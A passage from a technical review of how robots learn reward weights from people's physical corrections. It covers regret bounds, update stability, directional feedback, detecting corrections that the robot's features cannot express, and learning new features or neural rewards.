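After many corrections, a robot can follow the best path and still have the wrong weights, so its behaviour and its weights need separate guarantees.

### How fast the average regret falls

Regret is the reward lost by following the robot's plan instead of the best path, here measured with the person's true weights, θ\*. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved a limit on the average regret of the preference perceptron, which uses the weight update with α = 1. They assume that each corrected path recovers at least a fixed fraction, ρ, of the reward the plan is losing:

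θ\*·(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) ≥ ρ θ\*·(Φ(ξ\*) − Φ(ξ_R))

Here ξ\* is the best path under θ\*, and ρ lies between 0 and 1. The robot doesn't need the value of ρ. In the five-waypoint example, if the velocity norm spreads the change, a person who moves the middle waypoint exactly where they want it recovers 77 per cent of the lost reward, and a person who does the same with the first waypoint recovers 43 per cent.

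The proof also requires that all weights start at zero, that the robot learns every one of them, and that the planner always finds the best path under the current weights. After N corrections,

average regret ≤ D‖θ\*‖ / (ρ√N)

where D is the largest possible distance between the feature totals of two paths. (The paper uses a slightly looser constant.)

The proof bounds the length of the weight vector θ. Each update changes its squared length by 2θ·ΔΦ + ‖ΔΦ‖², where ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R). The first term is never positive, because no path scores higher than the plan under the current weights. The second is at most D², so after N updates the length of θ is at most D√N. The dot product θ\*·θ equals the sum of the θ\*·ΔΦ, which is the total improvement shown by the person's corrections. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the total improvement is at most D‖θ\*‖√N. The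 total regret is at most 1/ρ times the total improvement, and dividing by N gives the result.

If some corrections recover less than the fraction ρ, their average shortfall divided by ρ is added to the limit, and the regret may level off above zero. Random errors do less harm, since the assumption only has to hold on average. Jain and colleagues proved the same result for their robot's trajectories. Lowering the cost on average is not enough to make regret fall at this rate, although Zhang and Dragan state that it is. Someone whose pushes recover an ever smaller fraction could improve every plan slightly and leave the regret almost unchanged.

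A slow planner also weakens the guarantee. If the robot keeps the same plan for k corrections before it applies them, the limit grows by a factor of √k. With 100 updates a second and 200 milliseconds of planning, k is 20 and the limit is about 4.5 times as high.

The guarantee is of little use within one task. Average regret can never exceed D‖θ\*‖, and guaranteeing that it falls below a tenth of that maximum takes about 170 corrections with ρ at 0.77 and about 540 with ρ at 0.43. Few people would push a robot that many times. A robot that counts every control cycle as a correction reaches 170 in under two seconds, but the assumption then has to hold in every cycle. It fails if the person keeps pushing after the plan has become right.

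Regret may be much lower in practice than the limit. When Shivaswamy and Joachims simulated search-engine users with ρ at 0.1 instead of 1, regret rose by far less than the tenfold increase the formula allows. They also prove that no algorithm can beat the 1/√N rate in general, but their worst case introduces a new feature in every round, so a robot with three features could do better.

### Fixing the scale of the weights

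Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the best path unchanged. In the five-waypoint example, weights of −0.5 on mean height and −1 on squared steps give the same plan as −5 and −10. Measuring the error between two lists of weights is therefore of little use unless their scale is fixed. The founding studies set the scale by fixing the weight on velocity. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) likewise set the weight of one feature to 1 in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*.

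The perceptron's proof no longer holds when one weight is fixed, because it needs every weight to start at zero and be free to change. The perceptron also benefits from letting all its weights grow, because an update of the same size then changes their direction less, and later corrections have a gentler effect. With one weight fixed, a step of 0.54 in the weight of height moves the path as much after a hundred corrections as after the first.

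A similar argument still works. Let e = θ\* − θ be the error in the learned weights, and let ΔΦ cover only their features. Changing from the plan to the corrected path gains nothing under the robot's weights, but gains some amount I under the person's weights. The fixed weight contributes equally to both comparisons, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other, leaving e·ΔΦ ≥ I. An update therefore points at least partly towards the true weights, provided that the correction is an improvement and the plan is the best one under the robot's weights.

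The update changes the squared error by −2α e·ΔΦ + α²‖ΔΦ‖². Since the squared error can't fall below zero, adding up these changes over N corrections gives

average regret ≤ (1/ρ) × (‖e₀‖²/(2αN) + αD²/2)

where e₀ is the error at the start. The first term shrinks as corrections accumulate, but the second does not. Suppose the true weight of mean height is −0.5, the robot starts at zero, and no correction changes the mean height by more than 18 centimetres, so that D can be 0.18. With α = 3, the second term is 0.049 even if every correction recovers all the lost reward. A robot that ignored the person and stayed on the level path would lose only 0.044. With α = 0.1, the second term is just 0.0016, but the limit takes about 30 updates to fall below 0.044.

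One solution is to reduce the step size over time. Shivaswamy and Joachims analyse a version of their algorithm that makes the k-th step proportional to 1/√k and moves the weights back into a bounded convex set whenever an update takes them outside it. They prove that the regret again falls as 1/√N. Their result covers the robots in these studies because a set in which one weight is fixed is convex.

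The result depends on the reward being linear. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* fits coactive learning into a general method for robots. That method's bound on total regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, N, so it doesn't guarantee that average regret shrinks. The paper recovers the √N bound on total regret only by using the reward's linear form.

Because the steps shrink, a person who changes their mind later has to push much longer to teach the robot something new. By the hundredth update the step is a tenth of its original size, and a robot that updates 100 times a second gets there after one second of contact. Counting separate pushes instead of control cycles would slow the decline, and the robot could restart the count for each new user.

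### When one update reduces the error

Mehta and colleagues look at the weights themselves. They treat learning as a dynamical system whose state is the error e, and which comes to rest when e is zero. If g is the direction of the update (ΔΦ in the original rule), the new error is e − αg. It is smaller than the old one exactly when

α‖g‖² < 2e·g

This condition comes from Lyapunov's method, which uses a quantity that keeps decreasing to show that a system settles. Here, that quantity is the squared error.

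Geometrically, an update helps if it lands inside the circle that is centered on the true weights and passes through the robot's current estimate. A step aimed straight at the true weights helps if it is less than twice as long as the distance to them. If the aim is off by 60 degrees, the step has to be shorter than that distance, and at 80 degrees it has to be shorter than about a third of it. At 90 degrees or more, no step helps. Because the circle shrinks as the estimate improves, a step size that helped at first can become too large.

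In the five-waypoint example, suppose the level path again runs 80 centimetres above the table. The robot's weight for mean height is −0.3 and the true weight is −0.5. The plan dips by 13.5 centimetres in the middle, and the person wants it 9 centimetres lower but pushes it down by 30. With α = 3, the weight falls by 0.54 to reach −0.84, so the error grows from 0.20 to 0.34 although the person pushed in the right direction. The plan now runs about 15 centimetres too low in the middle. If the person then pushes up by 30 centimetres, the weight returns to −0.3, and it will keep alternating between these two values as long as they correct the plan with pushes of this size.

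People may instead adjust their pushes to the size of the mistake. The next table shows the weight after one and two pushes from someone who always pushes too far by the same factor, again with α = 3.

| How far the person pushes | Start | After one push | After two pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As far as needed | −0.30 | −0.46 | −0.49 |
| Twice as far | −0.30 | −0.62 | −0.42 |
| 3.3 times as far | −0.30 | −0.84 | +0.08 |

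In the second row, the weight overshoots each time but gets closer to −0.5. In the third row, it moves further from −0.5 with every push, and after two pushes the learned reward is higher when the robot holds the mug high. Mehta and colleagues describe the same behaviour in an arm that alternates between avoiding and approaching a pitcher because the person keeps overcorrecting.

For pushes at the middle waypoint, each one multiplies the error by 1 − 0.27αm, where m is how many times too far the person pushes. The weight settles only if 0.27αm is below 2. A step size of 3.7 removes the whole error after one accurate push but fails if people push twice as far as needed. With a step size of 1, the robot can cope with pushes seven times too far, but an accurate push removes only 27 per cent of the error. The designer therefore has to guess how badly people will overshoot. (A robot that tracks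 its uncertainty about the weights, for example with a Kalman filter, can reduce its steps as it becomes more certain.)

Reducing the error with every update does not guarantee convergence, although Mehta and colleagues treat it as sufficient. The reductions can become too small. Suppose the weight is again −0.3 and the person pushes more and more gently, lowering the mean height by 2 centimetres, then 1, then 0.5, and so on. Every push reduces the error, but with α = 3 the steps add up to only 0.12, so the weight never gets past −0.42. To guarantee convergence, each correction would have to remove at least a fixed share of the remaining squared error.

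People have little reason to correct a robot that way. At −0.42 the middle of the path is less than 4 centimetres too high, and many would leave it there. Once the weights are exactly right, any further push makes them wrong again, so learning also depends on the person stopping. The condition also assumes that true weights exist, but they may not if the robot lacks a feature the person cares about.

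### Training the update rule in advance

The robot can't check the condition during a task because e depends on the true weights, which the robot is trying to learn. *StROL* therefore trains its correction term, ĝ, on simulated people whose true weights are known. A five-layer neural network computes ĝ from the robot's state, its action, the person's action and the current weights, and the robot adds ĝ to the original direction g.

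Before the robot interacts with anyone, the program draws true weights from a prior, and a model of human behaviour generates corrections. Each simulated correction is the best one for teaching those weights, plus random noise. The network then learns to minimise the average of α²‖g + ĝ‖² − 2αe·(g + ĝ), which is the squared error after the update minus the squared error before it, so the network learns to predict the true weights from a single correction. If nothing limited its output, the ideal prediction would be the average of all the weights that could have produced that correction, given the prior and the human model. With the wrong prior, the network would move the estimate towards the wrong weights.

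The researchers limit this risk by never letting ĝ be longer than g. With one weight, the network can shrink the original step to zero or as much as double it, but can't reverse it. In the case above, it could shorten the step from −0.54 to the ideal −0.20. With several weights, it can turn the step by up to 90 degrees. The limit also prevents the network from fully correcting for a push that points away from what the person wants. The designer must choose how strong the correction may be, and the researchers recommend a weaker correction when the prior and the human model are unreliable.

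In the simulated arm task, *StROL* outperformed the original update even when people were noisier and more biased than those it had trained on. It lost this advantage only when its prior was wrong. In a highway simulation with 250 drivers, *StROL* made significantly smaller errors than the other rules when drivers behaved as they had in training. With noisier and more biased drivers, its errors no longer differed significantly from those of the original update (p = 0.051).

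In the user study, the learned rule led to lower regret (F(1.3, 14.7) = 9.1 for the effect of the update rule) and shorter correction times (F(2, 22) = 5.6), and participants found the robot more intuitive to teach. These results support the rule as a practical improvement, but they don't show that the weights converge for every user. Training reduces the average error over simulated corrections, so some corrections can still increase the error.

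### Learning from the direction alone

The overshoot in the table comes from using the size of a push. Jin and colleagues discard the size and assume only that each correction points in a direction that would improve the plan. In terms of rewards, their assumption is

a·∇R(ξ_R; θ\*) > 0

Here a is the correction, expressed as a change to the robot's motor commands, and ∇R is the direction in which changing those commands raises the reward fastest. Because the reward is linear in the weights, the inequality divides the space of possible weights along a flat boundary and rules out everything on one side. At the robot's current weights the gradient is zero, since no small change improves the plan, so the boundary always passes through the current estimate. In the five-waypoint example, a downward push means the true weight is below the robot's current one, whether the person pushes by 10 centimetres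 or by 30.

Suppose the robot knows only that the weight lies between −1.6 and 0, and the true value is −0.5. It tries the midpoint, −0.8, and the person pushes the arm up. The weight must lie between −0.8 and 0, so the robot tries −0.4, and the person pushes down. The weight must now lie between −0.8 and −0.4, so the robot tries −0.6. The person pushes up, and the next midpoint is −0.5. With several weights, the robot tries the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining region of possible weights.

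The directional method tolerates much larger pushes than a method that needs every corrected path to beat the plan. If the robot's weight is −0.3, a push at the middle waypoint has to be less than 18 centimetres deep for the deformed path to beat the plan. At a weight of −0.45, it has to be less than 4.5 centimetres deep. A robot that needs such improvements therefore becomes harder to teach as it gets better, whereas any downward push satisfies the directional assumption at both weights.

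With r weights (r ≥ 2), each correction leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of the region's volume. Jin and colleagues use this bound to calculate the maximum number of corrections their method needs to shrink the volume below a chosen threshold. In their simulations, this maximum was 55 for a pendulum with four unknown weights and 83 for a two-joint arm with five. The weights converged to the true values in both simulations.

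However, a small volume of remaining weights doesn't guarantee a small error. With two weights between −2 and 2, a strip 4 units long and 0.01 wide has an area of 0.04, but the true weights could still be almost 2 units from its centre. Xie and colleagues' 2024 method, which learns safety limits from directional corrections, avoids this problem by assuming that the person would accept any weights within some small region and that no correction ever rules out part of it. The remaining volume then can't shrink below the volume of that region, so the robot must find acceptable weights within a limited number of corrections. For a region that contains a ball of radius 0.1, their formula allows at most 9 corrections with two weights between −2 and 2, and 46 with four. They report that people taught a real Franka arm to pour water with tens of corrections.

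Jin and colleagues compared their method with the original update on the simulated pendulum, using three correction sizes. They tuned the original update's step size for best performance. With the largest corrections, the original update's regret rose sharply after about 30 updates, when it had almost converged. The smallest corrections, about two-thirds the size, prevented this but made learning slow. At the middle size, regret fell to zero, but the weights settled on the wrong values. A fixed cost on the pendulum's final state set the scale of the weights, so the wrong weights weren't just a multiple of the right ones.

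In a study with 17 volunteers, people taught a simulated arm to avoid an obstacle and a simulated drone to fly through a gate.

| Average result | Direction only | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|
| Successful rounds, arm | 98% | 80% |
| Successful rounds, drone | 94% | 82% |
| Corrections per successful round, arm | 3.7 | 11.2 |
| Corrections per successful round, drone | 3.3 | 12.2 |

All four differences are significant, but the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit for someone pushing a real arm. Participants used a keyboard, and the program set the size of each correction by how long they held a key, up to a maximum after half a second. A person holding the robot's arm can feel how far they are moving it and how strongly it resists.

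The directional method also has drawbacks that the original update doesn't. It starts from the centre of the possible weights, so the designer can't simply give it a good first guess, and its early plans can be far from what anyone wants. In the example with midpoints, the first plan dips by 36 centimetres when the person wants 22.5. More seriously, one correction in the wrong direction can permanently rule out the true weights, whereas with the original update an equal push the other way cancels the mistake. Jin and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging several corrections before each cut.

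*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer method that handles wrong answers more systematically. People compare pairs of robot movements instead of pushing an arm. Xie, Zhang and colleagues prove that if the robot treats every answer as correct, a single false one permanently rules out the true reward. Their method therefore collects answers in batches, assumes that up to a certain share of each batch is false, and rules out a reward only if it conflicts with more answers than that. The method also works with neural networks in place of weighted sums, and it clearly outperformed an existing method when many answers were false. A robot using it with pushes would have to collect several before changing its weights, so the person would feel no lasting response to the first few.

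## Corrections that the robot's features cannot express

The guarantees in the last section assume that some setting of the weights describes what the person wants. If the designer left out a feature, there may be no such setting. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) give the example of a person who pushes the robot's arm away from their body. The robot has a feature for height above the table but none for distance from people. The push also brings its hand closer to the table, so the robot learns to carry things lower.

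In the five-waypoint example, suppose the person pushes at the middle waypoint with 30 newtons away from themselves and, accidentally, 10 newtons downwards. With μ at 1/300 metres per newton, the deformed path moves 15 centimetres away from them and 5 centimetres down at that waypoint. The mean height falls by 3 centimetres, so with α = 3 the weight on height changes by −0.09. The new plan dips by 4 centimetres and passes just as close to the person as before. After five such pushes, the mug travels 20 centimetres lower but is still too close to the person.

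A push that left every listed feature unchanged would do no harm, but an arm's hand moves along curves when its joints turn, so a sideways push nearly always changes its height or tilt as well. The update adds whatever difference it finds, regardless of the reason for the push. (Accidental changes to features the robot does know are a separate problem, which the one-weight-per-push variant addresses.)

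### Estimating confidence from wasted effort

Bobu and colleagues detect a missing feature by checking whether a much smaller push would have changed the robot's existing features by the same amount. If so, the person probably wanted to change something those features don't capture. For example, someone who only wants the mug lower has no reason to push it sideways.

In principle the robot could learn this from Bayes' rule alone. Instead of fixing β, the constant for how reliably people choose high-reward options, it would keep a joint belief over the weights and β:

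b_new(θ, β) ∝ P(u_H | ξ_R; θ, β) b(θ, β)

The weight vector θ has a fixed length of 1, because scaling up the weights would have much the same effect as raising β. If some θ explains the push well, the belief concentrates on that θ with a high β. If none does, the belief shifts to low values of β for every θ. At β = 0, every push is equally likely whatever the person wants, so the push does not change the belief about θ.

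*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this full version for demonstrations, which the robot can process afterwards. The program tries 19 settings of the weights with nine values of β and approximates the denominator with 1,500 sampled trajectories. This is too slow during a push, so for corrections the program estimates β first and then the weights.

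The estimate of β rests on a simplifying assumption, that the person first decides what feature totals the path should have and then looks for the easiest push that produces them. The robot finds that easiest push, u\*, by solving

minimise ‖u‖², subject to Φ(ξ_R + μA⁻¹U) = Φ(ξ_H)

where U again has u at the current moment and zeros elsewhere. Applying Laplace's method to the Boltzmann model then gives the likelihood of the observed push, up to factors without β:

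β^(k/2) exp(−βλ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here k is the number of directions in which the person can push (seven for an arm with seven joints), and λ is the penalty on effort. Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

The bracketed term measures wasted effort. In the example, the easiest way to lower the path by the same amount is to press straight down with 10 newtons, so the wasted effort is (30² + 10²) − 10² = 900. With k = 2 and λ = 0.01, β̂ is 0.11. If the person had pushed down with 30 newtons and sideways with 10, the wasted effort would be 100 and β̂ would be 1.

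One weakness of the formula is that it assigns a high confidence β̂ to a gentle push even if most of the push is wasted, because wasted effort grows with the square of the force. For example, a push of three newtons sideways and one down gives a β̂ of 11, which is higher than the value for the firm downward push, though such a gentle push produces only a small update.

### Shrinking the update

The robot needs reference values to interpret β̂. Bobu and colleagues introduce a variable E, which is 1 if the robot's features can explain the push and 0 if they cannot. They collected pushes from people whose aims they knew, computed β̂ for each push, and fitted one chi-squared distribution to the explained pushes and another to the unexplained ones. During a task, the robot uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that E is 1 from each new β̂. It does this separately for each feature, because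 people often change several features at once.

For an explained push, the robot uses the ordinary approximate likelihood, exp(θ·ΔΦ), where ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R). For an unexplained one, it treats ΔΦ as random noise around zero that has nothing to do with θ. Combining both cases with the usual prior gives

θ_new = θ + α w ΔΦ,  where  w = Γ₁ / (Γ₁ + Γ₀)

Γ₁ = P(E = 1 | β̂) exp(θ_new·ΔΦ)

Γ₀ = P(E = 0 | β̂) (ν/π)^(m/2) exp(−ν‖ΔΦ‖²)

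where m is the number of features and ν says how tightly the noise clusters around zero. If the robot is sure that its features explain the push, w is 1 and the formula is the original update. If it is sure that they do not, w is 0 and the weights stay put. Because θ_new appears on both sides, the robot has to solve the equation numerically.

Suppose the sideways push leaves a probability of 0.2 that the person cared about height. With ν = 1, w is 0.31, and the plan dips by 1.2 centimetres instead of 4. But w is 0.82 at ν = 0.01 and only 0.05 at ν = 100, and Bobu and colleagues point out that the safeguard switches off as ν approaches either zero or infinity. Even with a sensible-looking ν of 100, a side effect of 30 centimetres at the middle waypoint would, oddly, raise w from 0.05 to 0.54, because the noise model gives such a large accident a low probability. Bobu and colleagues recommend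 setting ν with the same recorded pushes that calibrate β̂, but they have no automatic way of doing it.

### Tests of the confidence estimate

For the calibration, 12 people each corrected a JACO2 arm carrying a cup. The researchers asked them to change its distance from the table or the person, or the angle of the cup. The arm didn't learn from these corrections. The researchers later computed what β̂ would have been with different features on the robot's list, so the same push could count as explained or unexplained. β̂ was significantly higher for explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.9, p = 0.0017).

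The difference is real but modest, accounting for only about 2 per cent of the variation in β̂. The values are so skewed, however, that this figure may understate how well β̂ separates the two kinds of push. The 521 also far exceeds the number of independent observations that 12 people can provide.

Twelve participants then corrected a learning robot in four tasks. The cup was too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. In one task of each pair, the robot lacked the relevant feature. Each participant corrected the robot with both the original update and the confidence-weighted one.

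| Comparison of the two updates | Robot has the feature | Robot lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from the desired feature totals | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower with confidence weighting (p = 0.001) |
| Distance the weights travelled | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Shorter with confidence weighting (p = 0.0025) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the confidence-weighted update. (The 2020 paper gives F(1,7) = 9.15 and p = 0.0046, but those degrees of freedom would make p about 0.02.) Participants did not find the robot better at understanding them or completing the task, which makes sense because a robot without a feature for the cup's angle can stop learning the wrong things from attempts to straighten the cup, but the person still has to hold it straight.

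Ignoring a push therefore brings back the problem with impedance control, where the person's effort has no lasting effect. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working closely with someone should instead stop and ask for clarification when its confidence is low for every setting of the weights.

### A clumsy push or a missing feature

Low confidence can have another cause. Suppose the person does want the mug lower but can reach the arm only from the side, so they push with 30 newtons sideways and 10 down. The forces are the same as before, so β̂ is too. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a gap in the feature list from a person who doesn't behave as the choice model predicts.

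Confusing a missing feature with a clumsy person is tolerable if the robot only shrinks its update, since a change in height is weak evidence in either case. But it is unfair to people with limited strength or reach, because the robot would keep discounting their corrections. The two causes also need different remedies. Someone has to teach the robot a missing feature, while a clumsy person's corrections require the robot to collect more pushes before it decides.

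The robot can also be confident in a wrong explanation. In the demonstration experiments, 12 people moved a cup while keeping it away from their bodies, but the robot had features only for efficiency, height and distance from a laptop. From one starting position, the robot correctly had low confidence in every explanation. From another, some of the paths also stayed far from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that people were trying to avoid the laptop.

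Having the right feature doesn't guarantee high confidence either. The height feature added up the distance from the table over the whole path, so the best demonstration was to lower the cup straight to the tabletop and keep it there. Most people lowered it gradually because they understood "close to the table" differently from the designer, not because they were clumsy or had something else in mind. The robot could identify the intended feature only after combining all 12 demonstrations.

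More varied evidence generally makes it easier to detect corrections that the robot's features cannot express. Someone with poor aim will probably miss in different directions, whereas someone who wants more distance from the arm will keep pushing it the same way. But a longer feature list makes detection harder, because some feature is more likely to fit a given push by coincidence.

### Teaching the robot a new feature

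In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks the person for feature traces when its confidence, β̂, falls below a threshold. To teach distance from a laptop, the person places the robot's hand above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and leads it away until the distance seems acceptable. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights.

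A small neural network, φ, learns to give every state a feature value between 0 and 1. Its training data are comparisons: along a trace, each earlier state should have a higher value than each later one. For an earlier state s and a later state s′, the model is

P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Training maximizes these probabilities. It also treats the starting points of different traces as equal, and likewise their end points, so that values are comparable between traces. A trace of 39 states, the average in the experiments, gives 741 comparisons, so ten such traces give over 7,400.

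The robot then adds φ to its list of features with a weight of zero and returns to the push that its old features couldn't account for, where the ordinary update now works. The researchers have the robot change only the weight of the feature that the push affected most, which is now normally the new one.

The researchers tested this on the JACO2 arm with six features, including the angle of a coffee cup and a personal-space rule that required more distance in front of a person than beside them. With ten traces, the learned values closely resembled the intended ones for most features, even at points far from any trace. The exception was a feature that penalised passing between two objects. Training also went wrong when the network received both positions and orientations, because it picked up accidental correlations between them. The reported results use one or the other, so a person had already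 chosen which kind of information was relevant.

The researchers then compared the whole procedure with a network that learned the reward directly from demonstrations. Both methods started with two features and lacked a third; the first received ten traces and the second ten demonstrations. The robot that learned the missing feature separately had a more accurate reward and planned better paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal (F(1,596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001). Traces include bad states by design and concern one feature at a time, whereas demonstrations show only good behaviour and do not separate which features matter from how much each one matters.

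Experts supplied the data in those comparisons. In a separate study, 12 people gave ten traces for each of three features by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor. The features learned from their traces were much closer to the experts' than to untrained networks, and also led to better rewards than learning from expert demonstrations. All 12 had technical backgrounds, and the researchers had told them which features to teach. Someone teaching a robot at home would first have to work out what was bothering them, and for something like comfort they might not know where to start a trace.

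*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn before they start work. The person first teaches each feature separately, then demonstrates how to combine them. Teaching the features beforehand avoids interrupting a task to ask for ten traces, which is a lot of work for someone who only wanted to make a small correction.

Language can be a quicker way to change the robot's features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* describes FLEX, in which a language model edits the feature list after a remark such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The model can add a feature for the laptop and write the code that computes it, widen the feature to cover all electronics, and remove features that no longer seem relevant. Each kind of edit addresses a different fault. An older method that can only add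 features scored 1.00, the best possible reward, in grid-world scenarios with a missing feature, but 0.59 where an existing feature was too narrow.

The robot may also have seen too little evidence about a feature on its list. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot tells the person which features it is uncertain about and requests demonstrations that involve them. In a simulation and a user study with a real arm, these requests recovered the reward significantly better than random ones.

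### When an object has moved

A learned feature can fail when an object is moved. If the laptop was always in the same place during training, the network may have learned to avoid that place rather than the laptop itself. When the laptop is moved and the person pushes the arm away from it, no existing feature explains the push, so the robot asks to learn a new one. If this kept happening, the robot would end up with a separate feature for each laptop position.

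*Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) adds a check before the robot asks for lessons. The robot knows how far the object has moved, so it shifts the planned and deformed paths back by that amount, to where the object used to be. It then recomputes the confidence for each feature using the shifted paths. If one feature now explains the push, that feature probably belongs to the object that moved, so the robot makes it follow the object and returns to the ordinary update. If none does, the robot asks the person to teach a new feature.

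In one simulated example, the robot has learned one feature around a laptop and another around a vase, but doesn't know which feature belongs to which object. Someone pushes the arm away from the laptop's new position. Both feature totals are zero before and after the push, so neither feature explains it. When the robot shifts both paths back, the push lowers the laptop feature's total from 20.13 to 18.6, while the vase feature's total stays at zero. Leaving the vase feature unchanged would have required no push, so that feature explains none of the person's effort. The laptop feature explains all of it, so the robot attaches that feature to the laptop.

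The check requires nothing from the person beyond the push they have already given, but the only evidence for it is this one worked case, with the push applied by cursor. The method assumes that each push concerns a single feature. It is also prone to the confusion described above, because a clumsy push near the laptop might match no feature even after the shift, and the robot would then ask for lessons it doesn't need.

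### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Some preferences are hard to express by pushing the arm. For example, a person may care how close a cup on the table is to a laptop, but moving the arm alone does not change that distance. Ngui and colleagues propose letting the person edit the scene instead. The robot replays the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion is acceptable. The robot's path length, posture and height above the table stay the same, so none of them can be the reason for the edit.

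The FERRET method learns from feature traces, as in the work by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, but a trace can also record an object moving while the robot's path stays fixed. The person works in extended reality, where they can put a virtual arm anywhere without breaking anything and replace a full cup with an empty one.

FERRET's simplest model describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, its type, and attributes such as open, fragile or hot. It also includes the attributes of whatever the robot is carrying. The same small network scores each object, and the model combines the scores into one feature value. The model uses only relative positions, so it treats moving the laptop 10 centimetres to the left the same as moving the hand 10 centimetres to the right. Two other models replace the hand-built descriptions with relations learned from a graph of the scene, including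 relations between objects.

The researchers compared these with the original feature-learning method in three scenarios:

- When the only aim was to avoid a laptop, every model learned it from movements of the arm. From scene edits, the original method learned only a small region directly above the laptop, and the graph models avoided too wide an area. The simplest model learned about the same feature from both.
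- When a harmless cup stood beside the laptop, no model could tell from arm movements which object mattered, because moving the arm away from one also moved it away from the other. After edits that moved only the laptop, the simplest model came close to the correct feature.
- When the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup, the graph models came close to zero error for a closed cup, with which the robot had nothing to avoid. The researchers think this may mean that graph models are better at learning preferences that depend on an object's attributes. The original method has no input for whether a cup is open, so it treated both alike.

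The second result is the best argument for scene edits, since it involves an ambiguity that more pushes on the arm would not have resolved. But the researchers generated all the traces themselves and left a user study to future work. In a real kitchen, people move laptops for many reasons, and a robot that learned from every rearrangement would repeat the original mistake with scene edits instead of pushes. The person therefore has to indicate when an edit is meant for the robot. The method also learns only the feature, not its weight. The researchers suggest that edits that stop exactly where the motion becomes acceptable could reveal the weight, but they haven't tested this.

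### Replacing the weighted sum with a network

All these repairs keep the reward as a weighted sum of features. The alternative is to replace the list of features with a neural network that maps each state of the robot and its surroundings directly to a reward. In that case, θ stands for the network's parameters, and the reward of a path, R(ξ; θ), is the sum of the network's outputs along it.

With the shortened denominator from the original derivation, the gradient of the log-likelihood becomes

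∇θ[R(ξ_H; θ) − R(ξ_R; θ)]

For a weighted sum, the gradient is Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R), which doesn't depend on θ, so the robot can solve for the MAP estimate in one step. The gradient of a neural network changes with θ, so there is no closed form, and the robot has to take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time.

The shortened denominator also becomes more dangerous. It compares ξ_H with ξ_R alone, and a network can satisfy that comparison in countless ways. If the person guides the mug along at 10 centimetres when the plan was 40, a reward that keeps rising all the way down to the tabletop fits perfectly well. The robot needs other paths to compare with, and *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, by Mehta and Losey, generates them at random:

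ξ̃ = ξ_c + A⁻¹ε

Here ξ_c is the part of the path that the person corrected, ε is random noise, and A is an acceleration norm, which makes the variations smooth. The trajectory norm thus has a new job. In the original method it guessed the path the person wanted, and here it produces paths they presumably did not want. With r standing for the robot's original version of the same part, training minimises

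−ln[exp R(ξ_c) / (exp R(ξ_c) + exp R(ξ_r))] − average of ln[exp R(ξ_c) / (exp R(ξ_c) + exp R(ξ̃))]

If some of the variations run at 5 centimetres and others at 15, the network learns that about 10 is right. This works only if the person stopped exactly where they meant to. If they wanted 8 centimetres but stopped at 10 because the arm was stiff, the robot will learn that 8 is worse.

The same kind of comparison covers other feedback. A demonstration should score higher than random variations of itself, and if the person ranks two paths, the preferred one should score higher. The program trains three networks on the sum of the losses, limiting each output to between −1 and 1 so that the rewards can't grow indefinitely. It plans with their average reward. If the networks rank two paths differently, the robot can show both to the person and ask which is better.

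In simulation, two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings led to lower regret than six inputs of any one or two kinds. Of the three kinds used alone, corrections worked best, probably because each one responded to what the robot had learned so far, whereas the simulated person gave all the demonstrations at the start.

In the user study, 15 people taught a Franka arm from scratch. Five taught it to carry a cup low over the table, five to keep its distance from them, and five to scoop and pour. Each person used four learning methods and gave six inputs to each. Mehta and Losey's method had the lowest average regret in every task (F(3,12) = 6.9 for the effect of the method). It significantly outperformed two of the alternatives in every task, but it significantly outperformed behaviour cloning, which copies the person's movements without learning a reward, only in the distance task.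 Participants thought the new method learned the task best, though they didn't find it easier to teach.

The study provides little evidence about corrections specifically, because participants gave the new method two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings, while those using behaviour cloning gave six demonstrations. It also did not compare the new method with the linear update.

### Data and speed compared with the linear rule

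Mehta and Losey compared their network with the linear rule and with feature expansive reward learning, using simulated people and a real UR10 arm. Each method received one demonstration and 19 corrections. Feature expansive reward learning also received ten traces for each feature it lacked.

| What the robot knew | Result for the network after 20 inputs |
|---|---|
| All features | No significant difference in the table task; worse than feature learning in the laptop task; worse than both in the cup task |
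| Only the distance to the goal | Better than both in the laptop and cup tasks; in the table task, better than feature learning but not significantly better than the linear rule |
| No features | Better than both in all three tasks |

The first row shows a disadvantage of the network's flexibility. The linear rule uses only the known features from the start. The network was also given these features, but it had to learn that they were the ones that mattered, and in one task it had not fully done so after 20 inputs.

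The other rows seem to contradict Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, whose robot did better by learning the missing feature than by training a network on the whole reward. But their whole-reward network learned only from demonstrations, while Mehta and Losey's also learned from corrections to the robot's latest attempts. The corrections came from experts in the first comparison and from simulated people in the second, so it remains unclear which approach is better for real users who aren't experts.

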